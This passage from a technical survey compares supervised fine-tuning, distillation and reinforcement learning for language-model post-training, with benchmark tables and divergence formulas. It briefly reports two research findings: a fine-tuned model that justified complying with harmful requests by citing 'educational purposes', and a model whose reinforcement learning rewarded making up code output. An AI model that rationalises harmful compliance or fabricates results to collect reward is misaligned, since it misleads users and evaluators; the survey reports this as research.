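The first task was a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the researchers gave these new values in the prompt. Given a jack, an 8, a 5 and an ace, the answer under the old rule is 10 + 8 + 5 + 1. Under the new rule it is 11 + 8 + 5 × 1, so a memorised formula fails. The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to answer in the test with relative ones such as "slightly left". In versions of the tasks with images, the researchers also trained the model on black suits and New York,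 then tested it on red suits and other cities.

Both methods continued from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation:

| Task and change | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
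| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

For navigation with new direction words, the figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

Reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT in every row, but for different reasons. In text navigation it finished 90 points ahead, and 80 of those points came from SFT losing an ability that the checkpoint already had. In the new cities, almost the whole gap came from improvement through reinforcement learning. Under the new card values, reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the time.

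The reinforcement learning set-up also let the model see the verifier's response to its answer and try again. In the text card game, Chu and colleagues found that training with one round of checking raised the success rate under the new rule by half a percentage point, while training with ten rounds raised it by six points, so the gain depended heavily on the chance to revise.

Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first on this model. Every run that started from the base model failed, because its rambling answers contained nothing the verifier could score. Too much SFT was also a problem, since reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from an overtrained checkpoint.

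### What better demonstrations change

Every prompt in the card game's training data stated the same rule, so a model could ignore that sentence without scoring worse. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that this explained the collapse. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using a Qwen and a Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", the Qwen model solved no Sokoban puzzles when the prompt told it to use numbers instead. When the researchers kept that prompt but made the program accept only the original words, the model solved 93%, which showed that it had learned to play but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

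Naming the four directions with randomly chosen words in each training example raised supervised fine-tuning's success rate with numbered directions from 0% to 89%, compared with 69% for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations came from a simple search program, so this improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning.

The card game was more stubborn. These are the Qwen model's results:

| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
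|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the rule, as the second column of results shows. It barely improved results on Chu and colleagues' test (third column), where the model also has to calculate with numbers it has never practised on. To do well there, the model also needed demonstrations that wrote out the reasoning. With both changes, SFT overtook reinforcement learning on this model. On the Llama model, SFT scored 89% on Chu and colleagues' test against 76% for reinforcement learning, but with five cards it scored 23% against 37%.

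The victory itself drew on reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a third model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained that way on the same games. They also chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its average score on the tests themselves. Their Sokoban baseline was weak because its reward depended on matching the search program's move, so other moves that would have solved the puzzle received almost no reward. The Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of puzzles like those it was trained on.

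Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 maths problems and tested them on maths, programming and science. After one pass over the data, the models had improved greatly in maths but little or not at all in other subjects, as earlier critics of SFT had found. With eight passes, performance outside maths first fell and then rose above its starting level. For the same number of updates and the same batch size, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

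The choice of demonstrator mattered even more. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes over different examples:

| Training examples | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Solutions to the same problems by a stronger model | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
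| The same, with the model's long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The human solutions were mostly short, and some skipped steps. Training the model to copy them made it worse at everything in the table, including maths. Anyone who used such data would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. The last row is more surprising, because the game contains nothing about programming or science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model transfers habits such as backtracking and checking its work.

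They also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT on long reasoning did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, because total computation differed and GRPO's results depend a good deal on its setup. Imitation also made the model less safe. Some responses to harmful requests contained reasoning that justified complying, for example by citing "educational purposes". A rule-based detector found this pattern in 67% of responses from the model trained on long reasoning, 31% from one trained on the solutions alone, and 6% from the base model.

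In both replies, the imitator's data were richer than in the earlier experiments. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how SFT compares with RL when both use the same amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths by GRPO, which raised its average on twelve tests outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did as well in maths but lagged on the other tests. GRPO, however, had made eight attempts at each problem. When SFT used as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to equal GRPO's total, brought SFT to the same level as GRPO. SFT then outperformed GRPO when trained on a mixture of 90% solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

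Hou and colleagues think that training on more solutions helps because they include a wider variety of methods. Eight solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies are more likely than one to include an unusual route to the answer of 96. The researchers used a language model to label the methods in each solution, counted 138 methods, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often on other subjects. For a simplified one-layer transformer, the researchers prove that SFT generalises only to methods that are common enough in its data, whereas reinforcement learning learns every rewarded method equally. The proof assumes training on the exact expected reward. When training uses a handful of sampled attempts instead, rewarding successes can narrow the range of methods a model uses, as Zhu and colleagues found,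 so the theorem probably overstates how evenly reinforcement learning learns rewarded methods in practice.

Training on varied prompts fixes the failure of fine-tuned models to follow a changed instruction, and it takes almost no extra effort. Transfer to harder problems and other subjects requires large numbers of solutions that include reasoning. In all three studies, the solutions that worked came from models that had been through reinforcement learning or had learned from models that had. Imitation can pass on much of what models learn through reinforcement learning, but most of the gap between the two methods remains when the only demonstrations are short answers or ordinary human solutions.

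### What these comparisons can confuse

Several things besides the training method can decide who wins:

- Computation is often unequal. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train their largest SFT model and 60 for the RLHF model. Equalising it can tilt the result the other way, because reinforcement learning spends much of its budget on writing attempts, and SFT with the same budget makes many more passes over its examples. When Lin and colleagues reproduced Chu and colleagues' set-up, SFT's success under new instructions rose briefly before it collapsed, so a larger budget would have made SFT look worse.
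- Demonstrations can be too unlike the model's own writing. With one correct solution per problem, Hou and colleagues' model transferred better after imitating a GRPO-trained version of itself than after imitating the larger Qwen3-14B, although both gave similar results in maths.
- Answer format can pass for knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, Hou and colleagues' base model scored 9.2, the GRPO-trained model 45.7 and the imitator of Qwen3-14B 1.1. A score of 1.1 is far below what guessing would achieve, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the answers. This one test supplies about three of the ten points by which GRPO raised the average outside maths.
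- Either baseline can be weak. One pass over the data or careless human solutions will sink SFT, and a badly designed reward will do the same for reinforcement learning.
- A result may belong to one model family. Chu and colleagues used a single Llama model, on which reinforcement learning failed without SFT, yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed none. Hou and colleagues used only Qwen models. On the same long reasoning, Ren and colleagues' Qwen3-14B reached 66.0% on the AIME and the larger InternLM2.5-20B only 16.7%, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing on any test.

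Some researchers now treat the gap mainly as a data selection problem. For example, the method in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples for models that handle images to bring SFT closer to reinforcement learning.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment comes closest to a model for this kind of comparison. It kept the hyperparameters and the number of updates the same, so only the training pairs differed. Two passes of offline training reached 52.2%, while one offline pass followed by one online pass reached 59.3%. But both arms learned from preferences, so the experiment compares two ways of using feedback and does not test plain imitation.

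To compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning fairly, researchers would start both from the same checkpoint and use the same problems and equally varied prompts. They would tune both methods with equal care and choose checkpoints on problems outside the final tests. Any single compute budget favors one method, so they would plot performance against computation. They would count the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning and the resources used to produce the demonstrations, including the reinforcement learning of any model that wrote them. They would test several model families and report scores for both one attempt and many attempts per problem.

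The two methods should also receive equal amounts of human work. A team might have the same experts spend the same number of hours writing full, reasoned solutions for supervised fine-tuning and answer keys or tests for reinforcement learning. This experiment would be most useful to a lab that wanted to avoid reinforcement learning altogether, because such a lab could not use demonstrations from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Stiennon and colleagues identified this missing baseline in 2020, but none of the later studies described above includes it.

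## A stronger model as teacher: distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A lab can get demonstrations from a model much stronger than the one it is training. Imitation then looks far better than it did with human demonstrators, and in two well-known comparisons it beat reinforcement learning on every test. Other researchers have found the opposite. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how far the teacher exceeds what the student could reach through reinforcement learning, and in how many of the teacher's solutions the student sees.

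### Two comparisons from model developers

The first comparison, in *DeepSeek-R1*, used two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the other on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
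|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| The teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The gap between the distilled copy and the reinforcement learning copy is small on MATH-500 and very large on the AIME. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised the reinforcement learning copy's AIME score only to 60.0%, well below the distilled copy's score on a single attempt. The distilled copy came within about seven points of its teacher on the AIME, although the teacher, with 671 billion parameters, is twenty times its size.

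The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a teacher scores each token. It reports the compute each method used as well as the scores. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from larger models' written answers, then trained it further on maths and programming with one method or the other.

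| Training | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation, though its 1,800 hours leave out the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation also raised the student's results with 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not, and the Qwen team takes this as a sign that a teacher widens what the student can explore. That evidence is thin, because the rise amounts to one more problem solved out of the 30 on each year's AIME.

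### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, unlike the ordinary kind, the teacher writes nothing. One round on the problem about Beth's cookies goes like this:

1. The student samples its own solution, say "4 × 2 = 8, 8 / 16 = 0.5".
2. A computer runs the teacher over the problem and the student's text, and records the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
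3. A program measures the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at each position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student samples again.

Suppose that after "4 × 2 = 8, 8" the student gives "/" a probability of 70% and "×" 30%, while the teacher gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence at that position is about 2.6 nats, and it is close to zero wherever the two models agree. The loss therefore picks out the token at which the student forgot to turn dozens into cookies, whereas an outcome reward would have marked the whole attempt wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to be minimised as

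$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

where π_T is the teacher. There is no answer key in this formula, so the method is still imitation, even though the student generates the text.

The method avoids compounding error, as DAgger does, because the student learns from its own text, including its mistakes. For example, after the student mistakenly writes "8 / 16", the teacher may give a high probability to a token such as "wait", which starts a correction.

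The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a lab must be able to run the teacher. The student must also already write text on which those probabilities are informative, so the Qwen team first used ordinary distillation to give its small models basic reasoning skills. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that handle images.

### The teacher's style and the teacher's knowledge

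A teacher's solutions can show a student how to reason, such as by checking its work and backtracking. They can also contain facts and methods that the student lacks. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

The researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model answer each of 7,500 training problems 256 times, and dropped every problem it never solved. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions for each. They expected the small model to learn little beyond the teacher's style, because it could already solve these problems occasionally. They compared it with DeepSeek-AI's distilled version of the same small model, which had learned from the full 800,000 examples.

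The style-only student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model matched it when given enough attempts. DeepSeek-AI's student stayed ahead of the original model, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts per problem. The original model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts.

The original model solved 18 test problems only one to four times each in 256 attempts. Of these, the style-only student failed every attempt at seven, a copy of the original model trained by reinforcement learning at three, and DeepSeek-AI's student at two. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation must bring new knowledge to widen the range of problems a student can solve.

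The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The style-only student saw at most 30,000 solutions, so the two students differed greatly in the amount of training as well as its content. The teacher's method may also be new to the student even on a problem the student solves once in 256 attempts. The lead on AIME 2025 is only four problems. A better test would keep the number of solutions fixed and vary only whether the student could already solve the problems in some of its attempts.

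### When reinforcement learning comes out ahead

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight small base models on maths. For each model, both methods used the same questions. In distillation the student made one pass over a single teacher solution per question. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through reinforcement learning, except that the smallest student had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests:

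| Base model | Before | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
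| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven of the eight models, usually by a few points. With many attempts per question, distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning was the most accurate on all five models where the researchers had the budget to try it.

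The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tends to answer by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. The made-up output is often right, so reinforcement learning rewarded and strengthened this habit. Training on the teacher's solutions, which contained no code, removed it. Reinforcement learning builds on the student's existing habits, good or bad, whereas distillation can replace them.

Javaheri and colleagues also tried to improve the distillation. Letting the teacher attempt each question up to eight times and keeping only correct solutions added about one point. On the smallest model, more passes and more solutions per question brought no useful gain. None of these changes made distillation better than reinforcement learning.

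### Covering every method or settling on one

Javaheri and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction in which each training objective measures the divergence between two models. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions minimises the forward divergence, and the opposite direction is the reverse divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi_T(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi(y)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_T)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

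The forward divergence is large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. Minimising it pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's common answers, or modes, so it is called mode-covering. The reverse divergence is large when the student often writes something the teacher almost never would. The student can keep it low by concentrating on one of these modes and ignoring the others, so it is called mode-seeking.

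A hypothetical teacher makes muddled, wrong attempts 1% of the time and splits the rest of its attempts evenly between methods A and B. Both methods work on 90% of problems, and only B works on the other 10%. Two students are too small to copy the teacher exactly.

| Hypothetical student | Method A | Method B | Muddled | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 8 attempts |
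|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 67% | almost 100% |
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 | 89% | 91% |

Ordinary distillation prefers the broad student, which is worse with one attempt and better with eight. The reverse divergence prefers the narrow one.

Reinforcement learning has no teacher, but Javaheri and colleagues show, adapting a known theorem, that it can act as if it had a perfect one. If training maximises expected reward plus a bonus of strength β for varied output, H(π), then

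$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\beta H(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)+\text{constant},\qquad p^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so maximising the left-hand side minimises the reverse divergence from p*. As β shrinks towards zero, p* comes to give every correct answer the same probability and every wrong answer none. Reinforcement learning is then mode-seeking, and it loses little by dropping method B.

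Javaheri and colleagues call their explanation of the pass@k results speculative, and other evidence suggests it is incomplete. They measured accuracy at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token, so a student that spreads some probability over muddled answers should lose less accuracy than their explanation implies. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, yet the Qwen team found that on-policy distillation raised pass@64 where reinforcement learning did not. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distilled the same student on its own text with each direction of the divergence, and both versions reached a pass@64 of 92.68%.

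Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the student samples, while a teacher's solutions and probabilities can point to methods the student would almost never try.

### Adding a reward to the teacher's guidance

If a teacher supplies new methods and a reward makes the student reliable, a lab should use both. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of preparing Qwen3-8B for the same reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks:

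| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

On-policy distillation barely changed the student's score, but it added more than seven points to what reinforcement learning achieved afterwards. Pass@64 did not predict this gain either, since it was 80.0% after distillation and 80.4% without it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled student had moved closer to the teacher's probabilities while remaining uncertain enough to explore. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, made the student much more certain of its next token at words that typically steer the reasoning, and the student then gained less from reinforcement learning than it did with no preparation.

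That last result seems to contradict Javaheri and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions helped later reinforcement learning. Their students were raw pretrained models, one of which solved only 2% of the test questions, so demonstrations probably helped them produce successes that reinforcement learning could reinforce. Dong and colleagues' student already solved 80% of its practice problems within 64 attempts each, so it had less to gain from demonstrations.

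The distillation method that best prepares a model for reinforcement learning may also score lower at first. In a second experiment, on models that handle images, distillation with the forward divergence trailed the reverse version by 60.2 to 60.7 before reinforcement learning but led by 64.9 to 63.0 afterward. With either divergence, distilling on text written by the student worked better than on text written by the teacher.

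Wang and colleagues incorporated the teacher into the reward update. With on-policy distillation, their students improved quickly and then stalled, while with reinforcement learning they improved more slowly but kept improving. Simply adding the two losses did not fix this, and performance still fell late in training.

Distilled RL runs ordinary GRPO but changes how much each token of a successful rollout counts. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 90% and the student gave it 30%, the token starts with a weight of 3. The method then limits extreme weights and rescales the rest so that they average 1 over the rollout. Tokens in failed rollouts keep a weight of 1, because otherwise the penalty for failure would fall hardest on tokens the teacher rates as more probable than the student does. Removing that exception lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's score by almost nine points.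 With the exception in place, the student averaged 58.96% on ten maths tests, against 57.40% with reinforcement learning and 55.97% with on-policy distillation. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 58.98%.

### Why the results disagree

The teacher's lead explains a good deal. The next table compares each teacher with what the student reached by reinforcement learning. The last three rows come from Wang and colleagues' ten maths tests. The Qwen team used two teachers with slightly different scores:

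| Student and test | Teacher | Student after reinforcement learning | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 81.4% or 85.7% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, ten maths tests | 59.0% | 57.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ten maths tests | 59.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ten maths tests | 59.0% | 36.9% | 35.3% |

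Distillation was clearly better where the teacher was 14 to 33 points ahead and the student was fairly large. The 4-billion-parameter student could nearly match its teacher through reinforcement learning, so distillation had little to add. The same was probably true of Javaheri and colleagues' larger Qwen students. The 14-billion-parameter teacher was trained with a method that brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 82.2% and a 32-billion-parameter model to only 85.1%, so it was probably not far ahead of the 7-billion-parameter student.

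The results for the two smallest students show that distillation needs more than a much stronger teacher. A small model may be unable to learn everything a strong teacher could teach it. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 800,000 examples, and they scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% respectively on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues also attribute the result in the last row of the table to a mismatch in style, since that student had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and its new teacher was a Qwen model.

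The amount of imitation matters too. Kim and colleagues and DeepSeek-AI between them trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model in three ways, or tested others' versions of it. Their evaluations may differ in detail, but the spread in MATH500 accuracy is wide:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 60–63% |
| At most 30,000 solutions from QwQ-32B | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems | 74–75% |
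| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 84% |

Reinforcement learning does better than distillation on a small number of teacher solutions, but worse than distillation on a large number. Javaheri and colleagues used very few, about 8,000 for the weaker models. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B reached only 36.6% when distilled from a much better teacher. They found that more solutions did not help, which counts against this explanation, but they tested this on a student with half a billion parameters and tried at most eight solutions per question.

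Their tests also cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, which penalises students that have learned to produce long reasoning. When they used Qwen3-14B as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student's average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, and the limit may explain much of that drop. The limit may also have affected their comparison at 32 billion parameters, where a different team's reinforcement learning model scored 93.6% and DeepSeek-AI's distilled model scored 91.4%. Their tests are also much easier than the AIME, on which distillation had its largest lead.

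### Where the teachers come from

Every main teacher in these experiments had been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the Qwen team's two teachers, from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The team used reinforcement learning to train its flagships and distillation to train its six smaller models. These studies therefore compare reinforcement learning on the student with reinforcement learning on a larger model followed by distillation into the student.

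Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows what gets copied. They fine-tuned a base model on its own correct answers, and fine-tuned another copy on correct answers from a version that had been through reinforcement learning:

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model, MATH500 | 3-billion-parameter model, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 63.4% | 58.7% |
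| Imitating the reinforcement learning version's correct answers | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 63.6% |

Both sets of answers were correct, but only training on the second set produced the full gain. Reinforcement learning had produced better solutions, and a model could learn them by imitation alone. The model trained on its own answers had only one round of imitation, so more rounds with new attempts would probably have narrowed the gap.

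A lab can distil the world's strongest model into smaller ones, but it needs another way to improve the strongest model itself, because there is no better model to copy. Some researchers are trying to train students that surpass their teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) extrapolates from the difference between a teacher and a reference model, ideally the same teacher before its reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this method beat ordinary on-policy distillation on all three students but never reached the teacher's average. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds a stand-in teacher from an 8-billion-parameter model and a pair of 4-billion-parameter models, in a setting that contrasts models before and after reinforcement learning. Both methods could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed for the largest model, but they rely on another model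 having already been trained with it.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that on problems too hard for any current model, there is neither a reward to learn from nor a stronger model to imitate. Human experts are the remaining source of demonstrations. Their solutions exist for some of these problems, though a single solution can cost more than $1,000. Imitating these solutions directly makes a trained reasoning model worse, because experts write for readers who can fill in missing steps. For example, an expert asked to divide four batches of two dozen cookies equally among 16 people might write only "4 × 2 × 12 / 16 = 6".

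Mendes and colleagues therefore have the student rewrite each expert solution in its own style and add the missing steps. A model that is given the solution may jump to the next known result without deriving it. To discourage this, they give a copy of the model only the intermediate results, which encourages such jumps, and train the student to avoid what that copy would write.

They tested this on 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 32 attempts. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the share of harder test problems that the model solved within 128 attempts, while reinforcement learning on the same problems lowered it. They also improved models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with 669 olympiad proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check. So imitation can teach a model some things that neither its own attempts nor a stronger model would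 supply, as long as a person has already worked them out. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no solution to rewrite, and a model has to generalise from other problems or learn from having its attempts checked.

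## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model never could?

When no person or stronger model has solved a problem, a model can learn only from its own attempts. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, did not enable models to solve problems that their base models couldn't. Given enough tries, the models they tested solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Researchers still dispute this conclusion, partly because they disagree about what counts as being able to solve a problem.

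### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared released models trained with RLVR with the models they had started from. For maths, the starting models were raw pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests were six sets of problems ranging from GSM8K to the AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that solves maths problems with pictures, all of which had started from models with some fine-tuning. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

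With one attempt, the trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming.

For one pair of models, the paper breaks the totals down by which model solved each problem. Converted from percentages into numbers of problems, the results are:

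| Solved by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Only the base model | 4 | 18 |
| Only the model after reinforcement learning | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

If training had made no overall difference to how many problems the model could solve, a problem that only one model solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. A split at least as uneven as the 4 to 0 on AIME would then occur one time in eight, so that result could be luck. A split at least as uneven as the 18 to 5 on MATH500 would occur only about 1% of the time, so the loss there is probably real. Some of the five gains may be real too.

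Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training progressed, while pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) fell. The six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried performed similarly. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

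Next they asked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. Their measure was perplexity, which for an answer y of T tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers per problem from each of the base and trained models, and computed every answer's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model; a perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own most predictable answers, and they became more predictable as training continued. The researchers concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

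Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. In a 500-token solution, a single token with a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity by less than 3%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, instead compared Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning token by token, on 2,048 tokens of maths reasoning. The 5% of tokens where the base model was least certain accounted for half of the total change in log-probability. The base model already spread its probability over several options at those tokens, so the finding fits Yue and colleagues' interpretation better than the one-in-a-million case.

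They concluded that the base model effectively set an upper limit for the methods of the time. A distilled model, by contrast, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. They left open whether far more training, better exploration or interaction with an environment would change this result. The model they tested that was closest to the frontier was Magistral-Medium, which Mistral had trained from an earlier model purely by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven or eight more of the 30 problems on each year's AIME than the earlier model did, but this lead shrank steadily with more attempts.

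### Similar gains without any training

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a cleverer way of sampling might do the same job. An online essay, *What Fundamentally Does Reinforcement Learning Do?*, describes how Karan and Du (2025) tried this. They sampled from the base model's power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

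$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

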